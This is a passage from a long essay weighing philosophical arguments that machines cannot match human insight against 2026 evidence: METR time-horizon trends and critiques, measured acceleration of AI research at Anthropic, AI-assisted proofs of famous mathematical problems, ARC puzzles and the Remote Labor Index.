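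Deutsch's own account of human origins counts against this conclusion. He argues that evolution selected people for accurately copying their elders' complicated behaviour, not for inventing, since they invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. They could copy the behaviour only by guessing what it was for. On this account, creativity came from selection for imitation, which is much closer to a testable objective than to free thought. Developers also train language models to imitate people. Deutsch denied in 2019 that any AI could imitate new and complex behaviour as people do, so he could say that the models copy only the surface. But he can't rule out that selecting for imitation can produce creativity, since he thinks it has done so once.

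Deutsch also says that a human brain can, in principle, think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology could remove for people as well. Those are large exceptions, because a machine that reasoned as well as a good physicist, but a thousand times faster and without forgetting anything, would be superhuman for most practical purposes.

### McGinn on what we may never understand

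The British philosopher Colin McGinn suggested in 1989 that humans may never be able to explain consciousness, just as dogs cannot learn algebra. He thinks some natural property of the brain produces it, but that human minds may be unable to form the concepts needed to understand how.

McGinn's view would limit what neuroscientists can explain more than what engineers can build. Parents produce conscious children without knowing how brains produce consciousness, and engineers might likewise build a conscious machine without knowing how they had done it, or even that it was conscious. His argument also concerns experience, and gives no reason to expect a machine to be bad at physics.

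### From "nobody can explain it" to "no machine can do it"

In everyday debate, people often run these ideas together into a single argument:

1. Nobody can explain how people have insights.
2. Nobody can build what nobody can explain.
3. So no machine will ever have insights.

This is an argument from ignorance, which treats a gap in our knowledge as evidence of a limit. Even if both premises were true today, somebody might later find the explanation. The second premise is also false. For thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, farmers bred better wheat by keeping seed from the best plants. Turing expected people to train machines without knowing what went on inside them, and Bergen said of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful".

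*Artificial Intelligence's Homunculus Problem*, by Dembski, is an example of how the inference can go wrong. He wrote the essay when machine translation was still weak enough for him to call it a dud. He pictured a library of programs, each good at one task, and argued that real intelligence would need a master program to choose among them. Since nobody had "precedent or idea" of what that would look like, he judged that AI was unlikely ever to match us, though he did not call it impossible. Language models now switch between translation, chess and programming on request, an ability they gained through training without anyone writing a master program.

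The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland also accused Searle of exploiting ignorance. They imagined somebody who hears that light consists of electromagnetic waves, shakes a magnet in a dark room, sees nothing and declares the theory false. The magnet does make waves, but a hand moves it only a few times a second, while visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second. Similarly, a man with a rule book may be far too slow and simple a case to show what a brain-sized program could do. Even so, Searle and Feser do more than argue from ignorance. They claim to know that following rules about symbols can never amount to grasping a meaning, and a critic has to answer that claim directly. Larson's modest conclusion also holds, because someone who knows of no method should not be confident that one is about to appear.

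The defenders' best answer is that naturalists also rely on ignorance. Popper coined the phrase "promissory materialism" for the claim that science will one day explain the mind, but nobody has yet explained how brain cells come to mean or feel anything. Naturalists can point to their past successes, including the decline of vitalism, but most of these concern what living things do, and experience may be a different kind of problem.

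Naturalists have evidence for their view besides the promise of a future explanation. Some strokes leave a person speaking fluently but unable to understand words, so understanding depends at least partly on the brain. Feser can accept this, since he thinks the intellect needs the brain's images to work with, but a naturalist would expect it. Naturalists also don't have to promise an explanation. McGinn, for example, is a naturalist who doubts that we will ever get one.

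### Which of these would limit a machine

| Who | What is special | Conflicts with naturalism? | A limit on what machines can do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Understanding | No | No |
| Feser | Grasp of universal concepts | Yes, and he accepts the conflict | None that he specifies |
| Fodor and Larson | Abduction | No | Yes, for the methods they knew |
| Deutsch | Creativity | No | Yes, for systems trained to a fixed objective |
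| McGinn | Consciousness, which we may never explain | No | No |

Feser's position could imply a limit on AI if the immaterial intellect changed what people say and do in ways that no physical process could match. But he regards the soul as the form of the living body, not as a separate thing that acts on neurons. If the brain's physical workings can account for every word a mathematician writes, his argument gives no reason why a machine couldn't write the same words.

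Deutsch agreed to something like a test in a September 2025 conversation with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, covered in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman asked about a future model that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's account of gravity, and could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch said this would convince him, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He cares about the choice of problem as much as the solution because he thinks human thought is "primarily about choosing motivations", so a model that solved quantum gravity because a physicist told it to would meet only part of his condition.

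## Whether progress is slowing

Searle and McGinn give no reason to expect machines to perform badly, but the prediction that AI will stall is testable. If current methods are nearly exhausted, or if data, money and ideas are running short, measured ability should be levelling off. Ordinary benchmarks don't show this well, because scores flatten near 100 per cent whether or not the models are still improving. METR's time horizon has no top score, so much of the debate about stalling is now about METR's graph.

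### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with full instructions and a program that marks the result. To time each task, METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to finish it as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate. An AI model then attempts every task six times.

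METR fits a curve to each model's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The constant α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 4 and β is 0.56, that comes to about 141 minutes. For an 80 per cent chance of success the left side is 1.39, and the horizon drops to about 25 minutes. GPT-5's measured horizons in August 2025 were close to these, at 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes.

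A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which models usually finish several times faster. The model succeeds about half the time across such tasks, but its chance of success varies widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people METR times are new to the task, like freelancers on their first day, and someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

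### The November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

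*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update published on 20 November, added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that were more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Those figures fit METR's December 2025 estimate of five hours, since going from five hours to forty takes three doublings, or just under eleven months at that rate.

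| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, January 2026 tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The difference between 89 days and about 110 in the last two rows is very weak evidence of a slowdown. METR's estimate for the period since 2024 changed by about as much, from 109 days to 89, when METR replaced its original tasks with the January ones.

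Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement, where no program can quickly check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor said the results did not surprise him.

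This counts against the prediction that AI will take over research within months, since deciding what to test is a large part of the job. It would be evidence of a stall only if scores on such tasks stopped rising. METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields, starting from very different levels, so judgement might simply be further behind. However, the time humans need for a task does not predict AI success in every field, and it was a poor guide for questions about videos.

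### Objections to the graph

The tasks METR can mark automatically are tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the graph with figures OpenAI and Google have released on real internal tasks. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable models on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. That estimate is therefore about 12 minutes.

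A gap in this direction is not surprising, since METR has reported that AI agents do worse on messy tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic check. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if performance on real work improved as fast as performance on METR's tasks, it would trail by 18 months. Naam says that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. That is the best evidence of slower progress outside the benchmarks, although four months is a short period, and the horizon did rise. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses, and models would fail those however good they became.

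The 50 per cent threshold gives some support to Marcus's doubts about reliability, since few employers would keep a worker who failed half the time. If the example curve above held at the extremes, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 141 minutes would have a 99 per cent horizon of about half a minute. METR has not measured the 99 per cent horizon because doing so would require many more very short tasks. It expects that horizon to follow a similar trend, since the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates.

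Nguyen and Fithian object to the assumption in METR's curve that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. When they reanalysed the data from 26 AI systems without that assumption, they found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard. Above and below that range, difficulty rose with length much as METR had assumed. So a model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

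This weakens the early part of the graph more than the recent part, since the leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's original line. They warn that nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily with length for tasks of a month or a year, and that another flat stretch could make modest progress look spectacular.

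Errors in the human timings affect the trend less than they affect any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the analysis with allowances for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent. A mistake that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but does not change the slope of the trend. The slope would be wrong if METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people, and METR has not released the data needed to check whether it did.

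### Progress inside Anthropic

METR also studied whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

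The public estimate relies on a single scale, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the same benchmarks in other ways, and 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any change, but no version of the analysis shows a slowdown.

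METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is more confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Tadepalli, whose formula for research progress appeared earlier, attributes much of the acceleration to computing power used for research and development, which includes experiments as well as the final training runs.

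Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The index scores give readers some reason to believe that progress has sped up, but readers have to take the 80 per cent figure largely on trust.

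Even the public data can be interpreted in more than one way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that released models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at the old pace. Unreleased models make that harder to believe. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before fit the data quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump that came from building a bigger model need not happen again.

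### What the acceleration implies about bottlenecks

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If training runs are growing no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. In a formula like Tadepalli's, but with labour and experiments weighted equally, tripling the speed of discovery through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates a factor of about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

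Some economists hold that research needs labour and computing power in such fixed proportions that adding one without the other achieves almost nothing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks evidence from Anthropic rules out this strong form of the bottleneck view. The supply of labour there, counting AI's share, grew much faster than before while computing power did not, and progress still roughly doubled. Davidson's conclusion follows only if METR is right about the cause. If larger experiments produced most of the gain, as Tadepalli's title suggests, the economists' view would be easier to defend.

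Davidson does not think it rules out a later bottleneck, which he always considered the more plausible kind. A laboratory might double its speed before its human and AI researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Some algorithms may also depend on ever larger training runs, although METR foresaw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He thinks it "could go either way" whether the process would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of computing power.

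Cotra's argument implies that AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, because discoveries keep getting harder. If that help levelled off, progress would start to slow, but the slowdown would not by itself mean that the methods had reached a ceiling.

### What a stall would look like

If growth stopped tomorrow with the horizon at 40 hours, the stall could take months to detect. Had the trend continued, the horizon would have reached 80 hours in 3.6 months and about 400 in a year. A single disappointing model would be weak evidence of a stall, since the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than five times the central estimate. It would take a little over eight months for the stalled horizon to be a fifth of what the trend predicted. In practice, the stall might be detectable sooner, because models attempt the same tasks and errors in the human timings affect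 all of them alike.

Anthropic's index might show a slowdown sooner. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, scores are now rising by about 29 points a year. Six months without improvement would leave the company 14 or 15 points below that trend, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A mere slowdown would be harder to spot. If the doubling time went from 3.6 months back to seven, the horizon would still more than triple in a year, though it would end up at about a third of what the trend predicted. With measurement errors as large as today's, people could argue for months about whether that gap was real.

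The graph could also flatten even if models kept improving. A model that solves nearly every task in the suite has little room to raise its score, which is why METR needed longer tasks. Companies may also keep their best models to themselves, or delay releasing a model that fails a safety test. Good evidence of a stall would be several developers' unreleased models leveling off together on tests that still had plenty of unsolved problems. The plateau would also have to last, since the field has recovered from every earlier AI winter.

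### The record of predictions

Marcus's 2022 article about deep learning hitting a wall gave no measure of progress, so it can't be scored exactly. But GPT-4, released a year later, had a horizon of about four minutes, and a forty-hour week is 600 times as long. If there was a wall in 2022, developers got past it. Marcus can reply that they did so partly by adding the symbolic methods he had recommended. That would support his view of the technology, but not the impression that progress was about to falter.

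Forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win an olympiad gold by 2025, and one did. One event cannot show that a probability was wrong, but repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, and Cotra has been unusually open about hers. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20, so the forecast already allowed for some acceleration. By 5 March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The horizon of a working week reported in November is close to that 80th percentile, with over a month of the year left.

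People inside the field have also underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz.

Optimists have also been wrong, and Turing's date of 2000 was an early example. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, included a curve that put the 80 per cent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. In August of that year, GPT-5's was 25 minutes. In the discussion under a post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one reader could not see how any model would close the gap in the remaining months. Another pointed out that the scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench by the end of the month, when the best was about 75. Yet Mowshowitz now judges that the measured acceleration of research is several months ahead of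 the same scenario.

Most of the recent mistaken forecasts collected here underestimated the pace of progress, but they are not a random sample, because people write about the forecasts that surprised them. Far more of them also concern tasks with clear answers than tasks that require judgement.

Most forecasts made since METR's assessment have short timelines. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra observes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The gap is partly due to developments since 2023 and partly due to the forecasts covering different milestones,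 since a system could run an AI laboratory before it could do everything else people do. The earliest dates also depend on extrapolating a trend, and Naam's figures from real work are a reason for caution about that.

### Why a trend cannot rule out a ceiling

Many things that grow exponentially at first level off later, like bacteria in a dish. A common description is the logistic curve. If K is the ceiling and x is what pure exponential growth would have produced, measured as a fraction of K, then the actual level is

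h = K × x / (1 + x)

While x is small, h is almost the same as the exponential. Suppose the ceiling were a horizon of 400 hours and models had reached 40. The exponential would be at about 44 hours, a difference far too small for METR to detect, and the doubling time would have lengthened only from 3.6 months to 4. Less than a year later, the horizon would be 200 hours while the exponential would be at 400, and from then on the horizon could at most double.

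METR considered fitting a curve of this kind but decided against it because the data at the time showed no sign of a slowdown, and small changes in the data would have greatly changed the estimated ceiling. Those are good reasons not to publish an estimate, but they don't show that there is no ceiling.

Anyone who uses the graph to predict a halt faces the same difficulty. A curve with a ceiling at 400,000 hours, about two centuries of full-time work, would look the same today as one with no ceiling. The measurements don't favour a limit near the human level over one far above it. Someone who expects a halt near the human level needs a reason beyond the graph, such as an ability that models fail to gain however much developers train them. Judgement is the obvious candidate, and METR has only just begun to measure it.

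## Whether machines lack the abilities said to be uniquely human

Judgement is the latest ability that sceptics have expected machines to lack. They used to name mathematical insight more often. In September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, according to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). People less sceptical of AI also expected a long wait. Days before the proof appeared in November 2026, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050.

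### Four famous problems

| Problem | Answer in 2026 | Who found it | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance: how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart? | May: more than Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 | An internal OpenAI model | Nine outside mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture, about which maps can be undone | July: false in three or more dimensions | Levent Alpöge, using Claude Fable 5 | Several independent mathematicians |
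| Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers | November: true | Alpöge, using an unreleased Claude model | Dozens of people, using proof-checking programs |
| Invariant subspace problem | December: no | An internal Anthropic model | Anthropic's researchers and proof-checking programs |

Kai Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the unit distance result was the first time a language model had resolved even a "somewhat famous" problem. A result on the invariant subspace problem followed just over six months later. When a globe spins, its axis stays where it is, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every well-behaved transformation of a Hilbert space, a kind of space with infinitely many dimensions, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. The blog Matemáticas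 y sus fronteras reported in December that a five-page paper signed by Claude had constructed a transformation that doesn't.

### How the Jacobian conjecture fell

The Jacobian conjecture is the easiest of the four to explain. A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. One example is

F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

which sends (1, 2) to (5, 2). Anyone can undo this map, because from an output (u, v) we can recover y = v and x = u − v².

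The Jacobian of a map, calculated from its derivatives, measures how much the map stretches the space around each point. For F it equals 1 everywhere. Wherever the Jacobian is not zero, the map can be undone locally, meaning that nearby points never land on the same spot, though distant points still might. On the floor plan of a spiral staircase, for example, neighbouring steps appear in different places, but a step on the first floor may appear in the same place as one on the ground floor. The conjecture, as Tao (2026) states it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, was that if a polynomial map's Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points land on the same spot and another polynomial map can undo the whole map.

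Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and Harvard, set Claude Fable 5 to work on the Jacobian conjecture during the football World Cup final on 19 July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The model found a polynomial map that has a nonzero constant Jacobian but no inverse. A mathematician can check such a map by multiplying out the Jacobian, confirming that everything except a constant cancels, and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. A counterexample in three variables also gives one in every higher number of variables, because the map can leave the extra variables unchanged, but it does not settle the two-variable case.

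Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. A map in three variables with powers adding up to at most five has 168 coefficients. Even if each could be only −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3^168 maps to try, or about 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Claude must have narrowed the search enormously, which people call insight when a mathematician does it.

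### The Riemann hypothesis and the human share

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any point. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that this estimate is always very accurate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is within about 1.1 million of that number. Formally, the hypothesis states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line.

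In August 2026 an Anthropic employee challenged an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related question after trying about 650 ideas. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this to 67.2 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide, and the employee, who was not a mathematician, is very unlikely to have supplied it.

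The November proof involved much more human help. Alpöge, who had been drawn to the problem since his student days, began with a simpler version and steered the work towards a setting where he might combine two ideas. Claude then made a crucial late suggestion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 identifies the suggestion as a chain of "theta lifts", which carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another, in *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). In a Quanta Magazine report summarized by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Konstantin Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October release of several hundred results, most of which came from a single prompt.

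The argument also builds on earlier human work. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio observed that it draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Credit for another of the year's results, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, is disputed. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of starting on the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this.

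The Riemann proof is correct, whoever deserves the credit. Volunteers from the communities around Lean, the language the proof is written in, and Mathlib, Lean's library of established mathematics, checked it within a day. Their paper, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes four checks. Experts had already examined Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independent proof checkers then accepted every step.

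### Copying, searching and understanding

A model may score well on an exam because it has seen the questions before. It can't copy the answer to a question that nobody has answered, though it can copy methods, as every mathematician does. Tao said in a March interview that the Riemann hypothesis would probably require either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. After a first look at the proof, Tao (2026) thought, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that it used the full power of modern work in two large fields, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. That sounds more like a new connection than a new kind of mathematics, though it will take a long time to find out.

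Sceptics can still object that mathematics suits machines unusually well, because it is a verifiable task. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one of 650 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.995^650 ≈ 0.96

A program that can recognize a successful attempt turns a poor guesser into a reliable one. A manager with 650 draft business plans has no such program, so skill in mathematics may not carry over to management. But the search isn't mindless, because if each attempt had a one in 10^80 chance of success, even billions of attempts would almost certainly fail.

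The other objection is that proving differs from understanding. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI companies were harming the subject by treating its great problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but said solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Earlier that month, Tao (2026) had given the Navier–Stokes problem as an example. It has little direct practical use, since engineers already simulate fluids well, but mathematicians valued it for the ideas they expected to develop on the way to a solution. A solution produced mainly by AI might spoil it for that purpose.

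OpenAI's October papers illustrate the complaint. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) writes that they contain errors serious enough for retraction and fail to say which ideas came from earlier work. Torres describes research showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof, so a computer check of the Lean proof does not show that the written one is correct. De Toffoli and Duede add that anyone can in principle check an ordinary proof without trusting anybody else, but that this is no longer possible when nobody can follow the proof.

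These objections are to how companies use AI, and they also show that developers have been neglecting the skill of explanation. They don't show that AI proofs have to be obscure. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with heavy help from AI, wrote a readable proof of a related result about fluids. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that human experts have also worked through an AI proof of that hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

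### Novel puzzles and new ideas

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles so that a solver could not rely on knowledge of similar problems. After o3's success on the first version, his foundation released a harder one, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, and the average test-taker got about 60 per cent right. The leading models at first scored in the low single digits. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent, at about $14 a puzzle.

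The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the goal as well as how to reach it. People could complete all of them, while the leading models at first scored below 1 per cent. The repeated drops suggest that success on one version did not give models a general ability to cope with anything new. But the models caught up quickly on the second version, which is evidence against the idea that such puzzles need an ability only humans have.

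Research ideas are harder to judge. In a 2024 experiment, expert reviewers rated a language model's proposals for research on language processing as more novel than proposals by human specialists. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested the ideas in practice by randomly assigning proposals to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing it up. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the model's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones, and the model's lead disappeared.

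This suggests that the model was good at producing ideas that looked original and worse at judging which would work. Experts who read the proposals also had trouble judging this, since they had preferred the model's. The experiment used a 2024 model and one field of research, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It is still a better test of creativity than asking people whether an idea sounds clever.

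### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11 hours. No program can check whether an animation is good enough, so human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which it passes.

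The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5 per cent, or about six of 240 projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

A human wouldn't score 100 per cent either. If two equally good designers did every project, each would match or beat the other at least half the time, and perhaps much more often if the judges allowed many ties. So 41.3 per cent is below the human level but closer to it than it looks. The rise also counts against the view that AI improves only where a computer can mark the answers. But the index leaves out work that involves talking with the client or cooperating with a team, which are large parts of most jobs.

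Machines trail people in several other ways. METR's staff found no use for the tests that models designed, and expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced for Kapoor and colleagues. People still learn from far less practice, keep learning on the job, and are better with their hands. Machines have proved theorems that generations of mathematicians could not, but they are still weak in some of the abilities that matter most in research.

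### Strange intelligence

Kai Williams wonders whether AI might solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence is not a single quantity, like height. If it were, such a mix of abilities would be baffling. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and consider it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They call human intelligence "familiar" because we know which abilities usually go together in people, and AI "strange" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in other patterns, even within a single field.

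Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no principled way to decide how much each kind of task should count when comparing people with machines. Suppose a person scores 60 on both mathematics and practical planning, while a machine scores 95 on mathematics and 30 on planning. If the two count equally, the machine is ahead by 62.5 to 60. If planning counts for 60 per cent of the total, the same scores put the person ahead by 60 to 56.

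Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply this to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a program mislabel them. Critics such as Marcus have taken these mistakes as proof that the programs are superficial. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments showing that the programs were responding consistently to features people can't see. The mistakes look absurd to us, but our optical illusions might look just as absurd to a being that didn't share them, and we don't take those illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

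The same reasoning applies to successes. People who score high on IQ tests are usually good at other things too, because these abilities tend to go together in humans. They may not go together in a machine, so if a model proves a great theorem, only further tests can show whether it can also run a laboratory.

A machine that fails at most of a broad and fairly chosen set of ordinary jobs still lacks some of the generality those jobs require, though one bizarre mistake reveals little. None of this rules out superhuman general intelligence, although Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages as long as human and machine minds are built differently. If the machine's planning score rose from 30 to 61, the machine would be ahead of the person under every weighting. Anyone who expects people to keep an advantage permanently must name an ability in which machines will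 stay behind and explain why.

### When the list changes

The abilities that people call uniquely human have changed repeatedly. Many considered chess mastery a pinnacle of human intellect until computers achieved it, then decided that it had never required much intelligence. The computer scientist John McCarthy reputedly complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes a statement in which Buckmaster called the events of September 2026 a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In 1950, Turing listed things that people said machines would never do, and some of those claims have held up better than others. Language models now use words properly by most standards, and a counterexample nobody had thought of is a reasonable candidate for "something really new". The list also includes enjoying strawberries and cream, which nobody has found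 a way to test in a machine.

Some of these revisions were fair. People chose chess as a test because those who play it well are usually good at other kinds of thinking. Deep Blue could only play chess, which showed that the test did not measure what they had hoped. Chollet's change of test was also fair because he acknowledged what o3 had achieved, explained what the old puzzles had failed to measure, and published new ones that ordinary people could solve and machines might one day pass.

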